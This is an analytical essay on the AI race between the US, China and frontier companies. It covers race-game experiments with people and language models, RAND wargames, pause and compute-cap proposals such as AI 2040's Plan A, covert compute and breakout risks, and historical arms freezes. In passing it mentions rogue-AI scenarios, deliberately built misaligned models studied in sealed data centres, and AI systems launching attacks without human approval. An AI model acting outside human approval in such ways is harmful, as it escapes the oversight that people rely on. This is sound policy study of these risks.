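The formal models assume that competitors know the odds and calculate correctly, which real competitors may not do. Nobody can rerun the AI race to see what would change their minds, but researchers can watch people play simplified races in which the winner takes nearly everything and recklessness can ruin the winner.

### A two-player race

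For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing one anonymous opponent for technological supremacy. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. Two safe players earned 1 point each in a round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

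The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race would last nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only the winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which a player had chosen the unsafe option, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

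The table shows what a player could expect to earn in an average race if neither side ever changed its choice.

| Expected points for one player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the risk of a setback is 10%, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the game is a trust dilemma. At 90%, players who can change course can also choose safe once and unsafe from then on. Against a rival who is always unsafe, this deliberately loses the race by half a step, but it avoids the setback and earns about 17 points, more than drawing level would.

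From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but participants chose the unsafe option about equally often in both groups. A winner who always chose it had a 40% chance of keeping the prize in the 60% group and a 10% chance in the 90% group.

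The 10% group, which the researchers added later, was less careful than the others, but it also differed in other ways. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In an analysis that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the maximum risk had no statistically significant effect. Participants' attitude to risk, which the researchers had measured beforehand by offering a choice of six gambles, had no statistically significant effect either.

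The opponent's most recent choice was a much better predictor. Participants had more than twice the odds of choosing unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. Copying a rival in this way can prolong a race that neither side wanted, as in a trust dilemma. But Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan this analysis in advance, and they warn against reading the link as cause and effect.

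The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is less solid. After a round in which both players had been safe, those who were further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this result only just reached statistical significance, and only in one version of the analysis. For participants who had just been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to be unsafe again. Participants who chose unsafe when behind were also not necessarily being reckless. The setback could hit only a winner, so a participant who was sure to lose could choose unsafe for the extra points at no risk.

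In the experiment, a disaster hurt only the winner, whereas a loss of control over superintelligence would harm the losers too. That design should have made restraint easier than it is in the AI race, because winners suffered all the losses from their own recklessness. But it also made racing easier, because the loser was safe and the worst disaster cost a participant only a few pounds. The results therefore count against the hope that people automatically slow down as danger rises, but they can't show how people would respond to a catastrophe that would harm winners and losers alike.

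### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the same game. Most were small, cheap versions, and newer releases have since overtaken all seven. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

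Pham and colleagues published rates for five of the models at each level of risk, based on ten races per level. The figures for people leave out the first round, so small differences between people and the models mean little.

| Share of unsafe choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
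| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models responded to danger more than people did, and the two OpenAI models hardly responded at all. Claude Opus 5 responded the most, making unsafe choices in nearly every decision at 10% danger and in almost none at 90%. Its overall unsafe rate of 33% implies that it was mostly safe at 60% too. Two players who trusted each other would behave roughly this way to maximize their expected earnings.

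People also differed from one another far more than runs of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 records of play into 11 common patterns. The human participants showed all 11, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three, all mostly safe. Averages can hide differences in behavior, because GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option almost exactly as often as people did, even though people's choices followed their opponent's last move and the model's hardly did.

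Pham and colleagues then extended the game to three, four and five companies, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano made unsafe decisions 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rates were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. The researchers draw no strong conclusions from this, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

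None of these models is a reliable stand-in for a government, because the instructions can largely determine the result. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the boldest, the share of unsafe choices rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, by contrast, scores for risk tolerance had almost no connection with how they played. A researcher who told a model that it was a hawkish or a cautious president would mostly be measuring the effect of that description.

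A model may also play plausibly without following the game. Pham and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round had changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected earnings only 17%. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected the model's choices if P meant safe, but not if Q did. Stronger models may well keep track of the race better, but people at least had to pass a comprehension test before playing.

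Even a model that understood the game perfectly would not have to answer to voters, generals or investors. Model behaviour could matter more directly if leaders came to rely on AI for advice in a crisis. *When the world's at stake*, an article on the defence and security website War on the Rocks, argues that wargames should include AI systems to reflect their role in decisions, but that designers need to calibrate these systems first.

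### Experts in the role of governments

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put people in a more realistic setting. According to RAND, the players act as members of the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security. They discuss a crisis and recommend a response. Girven, a member of the RAND team, wrote in October 2025 that the team had run 52 of these two-hour exercises, based on nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. He said the exercises aim to prepare for a crisis, not predict one.

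*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of the scenario closest to the AI race. The players first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claimed to have reached AGI already and asked the government for direct support.

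The players' recommendations depended on what they believed about the benefits and dangers of AGI. Those who thought the first to have AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Players who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

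This fits the formal models, in which a larger advantage for the winner favours racing and a worse catastrophe favours restraint. It is also some of the most direct evidence on what might lead a government to negotiate, because the players had to explain their recommendations. Those who favoured an understanding with China did so because they feared what AI might do. In Zartman's terms, they saw a precipice ahead, and that was reason enough whether or not they thought the United States could win.

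However, the players already held these beliefs before the exercise, so it can't show what would change a person's mind. Nobody played China, either, and proposing an understanding is easy when no one can refuse it, cheat on it or ask for more in return. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another RAND scenario, in which the threat is rogue AI instead of a rival state, but the players again represented only the American government.

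The players in Two Moonshots most wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage and whether a company's claim to have built AGI was true. In a real crisis, much of the evidence would come from the company asking for support.

Intelligence Rising, an older series of games, pits players against live opponents, typically in four teams that represent technology companies and the governments of countries such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) summarised the lessons the game's developers published in 2024. A race generally emerged between the companies, which stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI system.

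Those governments had lost confidence in winning by developing AI, and some of them responded with force instead of negotiating. They had found another way to escalate, so they were not in a stalemate. A front-runner that convinces its rival it has lost the technology race might therefore be attacked before the rival agrees to negotiate. But these observations come from the people who designed and ran the games, and players could start a war without anyone dying.

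### Whether the players could perceive a stalemate

None of these designs tests ripeness theory directly. In the two-player experiment, the closest thing to a deadlock was a race in which both participants were always unsafe and neither ever got ahead. But they earned twice as much in each round as two safe players would have, and any harm came only at the end. AI companies are in a similar position as long as faster development brings in more revenue.

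The participants couldn't talk, make promises or sign agreements, so they could express a wish to stop only by choosing safe and hoping the other person would copy them. A safe choice alone doesn't show whether a participant had given up on winning, feared the setback or trusted the opponent. The researchers asked participants afterwards why they had chosen as they did and what they had expected from their competitor, but left these written answers out of the data they planned to release.

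Serving officials have taken part in some exercises, but those exercises were not about an AI race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) included senior officials among its 119 participants, who responded to a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) involved 15 to 20 senior officials at a time in Germany, the Netherlands and France, none of which leads the race. The participants in the two-player experiment were online volunteers playing for £2, not officials or executives of AI companies, and they had no career, company or country at stake.

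An experiment on ripeness would need to let both sides bargain. After each round, the players could privately report their estimated chance of winning, and the researchers could add the two estimates to measure mutual optimism. The players could then propose a binding limit on unsafe development. The result would support Zartman if proposals became common only once both sides had stopped expecting to win. If proposals instead became common when the danger rose, even among players who still expected to win, that would suggest that a shared fear of catastrophe can substitute for a stalemate.

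## Whether a pause would change the expectation of winning or preserve it

The players in these experiments could not stop the race. Governments and companies could pause it by temporarily halting or capping the development of more capable frontier AI. Most advocates of a pause want time for safety research, but a pause could also affect whether the competitors ever negotiate a lasting settlement. If they still expect to win, they will spend the pause preparing for the next stage of the race, but if they stop expecting to win, the pause will push them toward a settlement, as a stalemate does in a war.

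During a pause, as before, the rivals can reach a deal only if their combined costs without one at least equal the amount by which their combined expected winnings exceed the prize. But without a deal, they would now let the pause continue and race later if it broke down. Each side therefore estimates its chance of winning that later race, and its costs are those of waiting and then racing. In the earlier example, two rivals who each gave themselves a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 100 could only just agree on a split if racing would cost each of them 20. A pause could make agreement easier for them or prevent it.

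### Four kinds of pause

A competitor that pauses alone loses ground to everyone who continues. Its rivals can continue openly because nothing binds them, though they may suspect it of continuing its own research in secret. But a front-runner that pauses might lose less than it fears. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is right, a trailing competitor would close a gap of some months and then slow down, because it would have nobody left to copy.

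A unilateral halt reduces mutual optimism mainly by making the side that halts pessimistic. Suppose that side now gives itself a 30% chance of winning and its rival gives itself 85%. Their estimates add up to 115%, so if the prize is worth 100, costs of 5 for the side that halted and 15 for the rival are enough to make a deal possible. But the side that halted would settle for 25, while the rival would demand at least 70. A rival that confident sees no stalemate and has little reason to look for a deal.

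In a conditional company pause, each company stops only if the others at or near the frontier verifiably stop too, as Anthropic has offered to do. Participating companies keep their ranking and keep selling their existing models. Developers outside the arrangement, such as the makers of open-weight models in another country, can catch up. A participating company could also disguise research on a successor model as product work unless auditors could see what its computers were doing.

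The companies have also made conditional promises that work in the opposite direction. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Under both kinds of promise, the companies need only be as careful as their least careful competitor.

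An outsider can ruin the bargain even if it will probably lose. Suppose two rival companies pause, and a third, which had given itself no chance of winning, catches up and now gives itself 20%. The first two lower their own estimates to 65% each. The three estimates add up to 150%, so the bargain needs joint costs of 50. But the two that paused have cut their costs to 5 each, and the third expects to spend 15, for a total of only 25.

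A verified bilateral pause would stop the United States and China from training more capable models and let each inspect the other. The United States would keep its lead in models and its much larger lead in chips, and China could catch up only through research the agreement still allowed. Brundage suggests that inspectors could account for how each country had used its chips, because a chip can perform only so many operations per second. They would try to reduce the computing they couldn't account for, which he calls "dark compute", to an acceptable level. Research on algorithms could still continue in secret.

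A cap lets development continue below a limit. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Gigawatt-scale sites are visible from space, and the post argues that recursive self-improvement depends on building many more of them. The cap would largely preserve the ranking in computing power, but companies could still improve their algorithms, so a Chinese company with better ideas could overtake an American one. A hidden project could also use any better algorithm that leaked.

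### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal, Plan A, caps algorithms and lets computing power grow. It comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the non-profit AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to Plan A in 2029, about a year before companies would otherwise have fully automated AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. *AI 2040* recommends the plan. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its authors put the probability of something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

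The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports its authors' estimate that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips (*Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The governments then jointly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities until AI systems match the best human experts in the mid-2030s. At that point they pause and use those systems to work on alignment for as long as it takes.

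Meanwhile, the plan requires companies to disclose how they train their models. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that this means "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a finished model. He and his co-authors expect dozens of companies around the world to reach the frontier as a result. They also want to prevent any country from gaining an economic lead. Alexander calculates that if the American and Chinese economies started out equal, and American output grew by 150% a year and Chinese output by 100%, the American economy would be nine times the size of the Chinese one after ten years. The plan therefore confines the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties can monitor.

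The proposed deal relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" for enforcement. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, where the United States could destroy them. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. A side that broke the agreement would lose its computers, and could expect to destroy its rival's.

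### Learning without a contest

In *Bargaining and War* (2000), the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner argued that enemies learn from fighting how a war is likely to turn out, which can make a settlement possible. Branislav Slantchev developed the idea in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003). He reasoned that either side can bluff in talks but neither can fake the result of a battle, so their expectations move closer together as results accumulate. They settle once they have little more to learn by fighting.

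AI companies could learn from their releases in a similar way. Suppose each of two companies sees a 60% chance that it is the stronger developer, a 10% chance that its rival is, and a 30% chance that they are evenly matched. A stronger developer would have the better model in 80% of rounds and eventually win outright. If the companies were evenly matched, each would have the better model half the time, and neither would ever win. The table shows how rational companies would revise their estimates if they took turns in the lead.

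| Rounds completed | Chance each gives itself of winning | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 120% |
| 2 | 51% | 103% |
| 4 | 42% | 84% |
| 6 | 33% | 65% |

If the companies paused after two rounds, their combined expectations of winning would still be slightly too high. After four more rounds, both would think it most likely that nobody could win. But a company that had ruled out an even match would learn nothing from the same six rounds, because its defeats would cancel out its victories.

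This is a real argument against an early pause, but it assumes that no round is final. In a race for superintelligence, a competitor might not learn that it was weaker until its rival had already won. It may also be hard to predict from current models' results which company would do best once AI systems did the research.

During a pause, rivals can also learn about their chances of winning if they have to disclose enough. Under Plan A, Chinese and American researchers would read each other's methods, so they could judge who was better at inventing them. If inspectors only counted chips, they would confirm that the United States has more, which both governments already knew, and each government could continue to believe that its own researchers would win.

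Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the 2025 volume, argues that the real danger is an "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI arrives. Governments that do not know a rival's capabilities and intentions tend to assume the worst. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks a fast, fairly open race would be safer than a slow, secret one, and that AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

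A pause would lengthen the period that worries Kreps. But she assumes that governments can see benchmark results, the size of training runs and other signs of progress, and she recommends tracking computing power and energy use. Inspectors could provide that information during a pause too. Her argument is therefore strongest against a pause without inspections. She also admits that openness can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose to one that hides it.

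Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger, and the volume's editors contrast his view with Kreps's, though he does not answer Kreps by name. He writes that companies used to hold back some finished models for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. If the balance between states could change that fast, leaders would have no time to develop the understandings that eventually steadied the Cold War, and might strike first because they thought a rival was about to escape their reach. He also notes that past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation. A fast race would probably be over before anyone could make it as open as Kreps's argument requires, so Brundage has the better case on this point.

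However, more openness could also encourage racing. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier work in which competitors who know too much about each other's progress take more risks, and they expect states to be more willing to pause when they are unsure who is ahead. Uncertainty can encourage restraint by making a front-runner doubt its lead, but it can also encourage racing by letting both sides believe they are ahead. Inspectors who found two rivals to be level would correct that belief. But they might also make racing more tempting, because in the model a competitor gains most from cutting corners when the race is close.

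### Who would stay ahead

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause leaves each state's chance of winning unchanged, at 73% for the front-runner in the earlier example. The two states' chances always add up to 100%, so they are never mutually optimistic. The model can help explain why states would want a pause, but Roussel and colleagues assume, rather than show, that a pause would not change their chances.

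If the laggard instead closed half the gap during the pause and the other values stayed the same, the front-runner's chance of winning would fall to 62%. Before the pause, the front-runner would have accepted mutual restraint however mild a catastrophe was. Afterwards, it would accept restraint only if a catastrophe was at least a third as bad as a safe win was good. The laggard's threshold would fall from 1.57 to 1.19. A pause that allows catching up would therefore make the laggard more willing to continue it and the front-runner less willing.

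Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington will probably reject an agreement that gives China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and that Beijing will see an agreement that preserves a decisive American advantage as containment. A shared fear of losing control of AI does not settle which of these agreements the two countries should sign.

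Plan A expects China to accept a deal because it is losing and would therefore find an enforced tie attractive. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, doubts that Chinese leaders think they are losing. The critic puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months, but notes that China produces more electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other things. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind usually does. But a deal needs both sides, and the same reasoning implies that the side in front would be harder to persuade.

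Plan A reduces the American lead during the pause but partly restores it if the pause fails. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, explains how the plan divides the world's computing power.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing power in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Chips in storage, safe from destruction | 80% | 8% | 12% |

The chips in storage keep the proportions from before the deal, so if each side destroyed the other's active data centres, the American advantage over China would rise from a little under two to one to ten to one. Kokotajlo says a breakdown is meant to return things roughly to the situation before the deal. This deliberately locks in the earlier balance, and an American president who thought ten to one was enough to win in 2029 could think so again in 2039.

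China would not return entirely to its old position, though. Davidson points out that by then it would know the best algorithms and probably the best chip designs, and that its industrial strength would let it rebuild quickly. American leaders could take hope from the chips in storage and Chinese leaders from their factories, so both governments could end a ten-year pause as optimistic about winning as they were when it began.

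### Hidden research and stored hardware

A competitor could agree to a pause and still expect to win by cheating. *Additional research for Plan A* and the discussion below it estimate how much computing power China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total, and the median is 1.5 million H100 equivalents before allowing for the chance of later detection. Even a small percentage can be a lot of hardware, since the median is more than 18 times the estimated capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger.

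Alexander reports that the authors calculated a hidden project would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the runaway growth in AI capability that recursive self-improvement might cause. Progress depends heavily on computing power, and open projects would have far more of it than hidden ones. But the authors say their team members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that they remain quite uncertain.

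Existing export controls give some idea of how hard the chips would be to find. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and trade and company data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China. Universities acquire some, others pass through Southeast Asia, and a $4.6 billion importer with a complicated ownership structure may supply more. Investigators would be most likely to miss chips that have already passed through false or incomplete records. If China cooperated sincerely, a joint search would be more likely to succeed than American enforcement alone.

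A more efficient algorithm could make the hidden chips far more useful. One participant in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* imagined that both governments had learned how to build a superintelligence on modest hardware. Each could then run one in secret, and only fear of the result would stop it. Holding back for that reason takes much more conviction than accepting limits that a rival can check.

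The legal hardware may be a bigger problem. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while limits on software hold AI back. Davidson compares this to stacking dry tinder around a fire. He uses Plan A's own estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

| If the deal broke down in | Growth in computing power since 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for what would have taken a year |
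|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | 25 times as fast | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times as fast | Less than a day |

Banned software would add to the danger. Companies would publish every new algorithm, and an international body would ban the ones it judged too dangerous. A government that broke the agreement could use all the banned algorithms at once. Without a pause, a lead of a few months might not be decisive. After a decade of this kind of pause, a lead of one week could be enough, so the pause would have created a way to win.

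Whether a breakout looked winnable would depend on how much each side feared the other's response. The rival would have to notice the violation within hours or days, destroy the violator's data centres before they could be defended, and be willing to lose its own in return. Davidson doubts each of these steps. Suppose each side gives its rival an 80% chance of completing each step, as in the earlier sabotage example, and expects to win if nobody stops it. Each side then puts its own chance of winning at 49%. The two estimates add up to 98%, which is below 100%, so the sides are not mutually optimistic.

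If each side instead sees only a 50% chance that its rival would be willing to act, its own chance of winning rises to 68%. The two sides' chances then add up to 136%, and a lasting deal would need joint costs of 36. Davidson worries most about willingness. By the time a government discovered a violation, the violator might have copied its new model to a safe place, so destroying the data centres would not necessarily stop it. To prevent rebuilding, the government would also have to destroy the violator's chip factories and robots, and it would lose its own in return, destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson even considers letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval.

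The two sides might not agree that a violation had happened. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence of an AI breakout would be the opinions of experts who often disagree. Plan A also has no procedure for settling disputes about what is safe. In one scene, American regulators want to ban a Chinese technique that lets AI learn on the job, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. A president who expected many such arguments might doubt that any one of them would end in an attack.

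Davidson leans towards starting with the opposite kind of cap, which bans new data centres and chip factories but lets software improve slowly, so that a violator would have much less hardware to seize. He concedes that better software would leak to hidden projects more easily than chips would, and that large models with readable reasoning are probably safer than small, efficient ones. He isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but notes that governments could add hardware later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy existing hardware. Another participant in the discussion of Plan A thought that strict limits on the supply of chips could provide an extra 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

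### What waiting would cost

A pause would relieve some of the pain that pushes rivals towards a settlement. The Continuations post counts this relief as a benefit. It argues that customers will need years to absorb what current models can do, so the companies could cut spending on data centres during a negotiated pause while revenue caught up. Share prices would probably fall, but by less than if the boom continued and then collapsed.

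This relief makes a lasting settlement harder to reach. In the original example, each side expected racing to cost it 20, and their joint costs of 40 were just enough for them to agree to end the race. If a verified pause cuts each side's cost to 5 and changes nothing else, their joint costs fall to 10. That is too low for a settlement, and it leaves them in a stalemate they can comfortably tolerate.

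A prosperous pause might be different, because both sides would have more to lose if it ended. In the Plan A scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33. A government that expected a breakdown to destroy most of its economy would have more reason not to race, which would make a settlement easier to reach. Zartman would call the shared wealth a mutually enticing opportunity. But the same wealth makes it harder to believe that either side would order the attack, so both governments would have less reason to fear that loss.

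### How a pause could lower the hope of winning

A pause would give researchers time to find out how hard it is to control advanced AI. Under Plan A, they would put AI systems as capable as top human experts into sealed data centres, deliberately build some misaligned ones and study how they behaved. The table continues the example of a verified pause between two sides that each give themselves a 70% chance of finishing first. It counts a loss of control only as a failure to win the prize, so it understates how much a serious risk of this would encourage a deal.

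| What both sides believe | Chance each gives itself of winning safely | Joint costs needed | Joint costs expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner would keep control | 70% | 40 | 10 |
| A 25% chance of losing control | 52.5% | 5 | 10 |
| A 5% chance of losing control | 66.5% | 33 | 10 |

Bad news about safety makes a deal possible even though neither side has become less confident of finishing first. Once researchers reduce the danger to 5%, the deal is no longer possible. If a pause meant to solve alignment succeeded, it would therefore remove one of the main reasons for continuing it. To address this, Plan A proposes giving fully aligned AI systems the final say over enforcement before anyone builds a superintelligence. Both governments would have to trust those systems more than they trusted each other, and agree to the arrangement while each still thought it could win.

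Successful inspections would mainly make an agreement seem possible. Kokotajlo expects about 99% of the relevant computing power to be in large data centres that governments could declare, and monitoring equipment to add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new centre. If inspectors worked at these sites for several years and caught minor violations, each government would have more reason to believe that the other could show restraint. That belief is part of what Zartman calls a way out, but it would lower a government's estimate of its chances of winning only if that government had been counting on cheating.

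When a laggard catches up, the front-runner should lower its estimate of its chance of winning, but the laggard may raise its own by as much or more. If the front-runner's estimate falls from 80% to 55% while the laggard's rises from 40% to 65%, the two still add up to 120%, and the laggard is now the more optimistic side. A laggard's progress reduces mutual optimism only if both sides can see that they have become equal and neither expects to pull ahead again.

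Sharing the benefits would work by reducing the prize, which is how much better off the winner would be than the loser. If shared technology and income cut that difference from 100 to 25, two sides that each put their own chance of winning at 70% would need joint costs of only 10, which they would have even in a comfortable pause. Under Plan A, other countries would host data centres, use the same AI systems and receive part of the wealth.

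However, sharing works only for benefits that the loser could keep if the pause broke down. A winner could cut off a rival's income or its access to a model on the first day. It could not take back published algorithms or the skills of foreign engineers, but a large stock of idle chips might let it build a superintelligence in a week that made those skills worthless, which could cancel out the effect of years of sharing.

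### What would tell the two effects apart

Whether a pause changes competitors' expectation of winning depends more on its design than its length. They are likely to go on expecting victory if they keep their research secret, build up hardware that they could quickly redirect, and know that a breakdown of the pause would restore a former advantage. They are more likely to lose that hope if they can see each other's research, hold little spare computing power, and expect a rival to detect and stop a breakout before it succeeds. Plan A makes research open but leaves a lot of spare hardware, so it has to rely on its threat of destruction to deter a breakout. A limit on new data centres would restrict spare hardware but leave the two countries free to compete in secret over algorithms.

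Governments' actions during a pause would be better evidence of its effect than their statements, because a government preparing to resume the race would praise the agreement as warmly as one that had given up on winning. A government that still hoped to win would protect things that are valuable only if the race resumes, by keeping chips in storage, holding its research teams together and insisting on a short notice period for leaving. If both governments agreed at successive renewals to scrap stored chips and lengthen the notice period, they would be giving up things that could help them win.

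Both governments might pause because they no longer believe the race can have a winner, or they might pause out of fear while each still expects to finish first. Their response to a convincing way to control superintelligence would distinguish the two explanations. If researchers announced one and both governments began preparing to race, the pause would have preserved their expectation of winning. If both left the limits in place, they would probably have stopped believing that the race had a winner.

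## What past arms freezes did to rivals' hopes of superiority

No government has paused frontier AI, so the best evidence of how a freeze affects rivals' hopes of superiority comes from arms control. The great powers tried to freeze battleships in 1922, atomic bombs in 1946, nuclear tests between 1958 and 1963, and missiles in 1972. Who was ahead, whether anyone still expected to gain superiority, what the freeze covered, where the competition moved and what the rivals believed afterwards all matter in each case.

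### The battleship holiday of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, called on them to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap existing ships that he named and keep their fleets to a fixed ratio, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set that ratio at 5:5:3, with Japan allowed the smallest fleet, and halted most building for ten years. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* lists limits of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 tons for Japan, with more than 1.6 million tons to be scrapped.

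Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had the industry to overtake everyone. Japan's navy was taking close to a third of the national budget. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* quotes Japan's delegates as saying they wanted "to escape the burden of defense that stifles our industry". Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, thought Japan could not win a building race against America. For him, at least, the race was painful and unwinnable, as Zartman's theory requires.

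In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia (Maurer, 2018, *The Purposes of Arms Control*). One American critic at the time thought Japan had wanted this all along, and dismissed the argument over the ratio as "merely a cloud of dust" (*A Naval View of the Washington Treaties*, 1922, Teaching American History). He was angry about the treaty and probably gave the Japanese too much credit for planning, but he was right that a weaker fleet close to home could beat a stronger one with no base nearby. Each side could therefore sign and still believe it had gained the advantage where it mattered.

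The competition moved to cruisers, submarines and destroyers, because the treaty didn't limit their numbers. It did limit the size and guns of each cruiser, and all the main navies began building cruisers up to the permitted size, until a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited their numbers too. By then many Japanese officers agreed with Katō Kanji, the Japanese delegation's senior naval expert in 1921, who had thought a fleet 60% the size of the American one was too small to defend Japan. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving, and the limits expired two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, the heaviest battleship in history.

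The freeze had depended on one group of leaders who believed that Japan could not win, and the officers who later gained control of the navy did not share that belief. Stedman found that the opposite can happen, as in Zimbabwe, when a new leader recognises a stalemate that the last one refused to see.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June its delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic work, license the rest and carry out inspections. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the plan for lessons about powerful technologies, including AI.

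The authority was meant to do atomic research as well as police it. The American report behind the plan argued that an agency that only enforced the rules would know too little to recognise new threats, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. An agency that only inspected AI companies would have the same problem.

The plan's main weakness was the order of its steps. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the United States would have reduced its stockpile in stages, each only after a stage of international control was in place. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first. The United States was offering to give up its supremacy, as the University of Groningen's *International atom control urged* states, but the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs, without being certain when the last stage would come.

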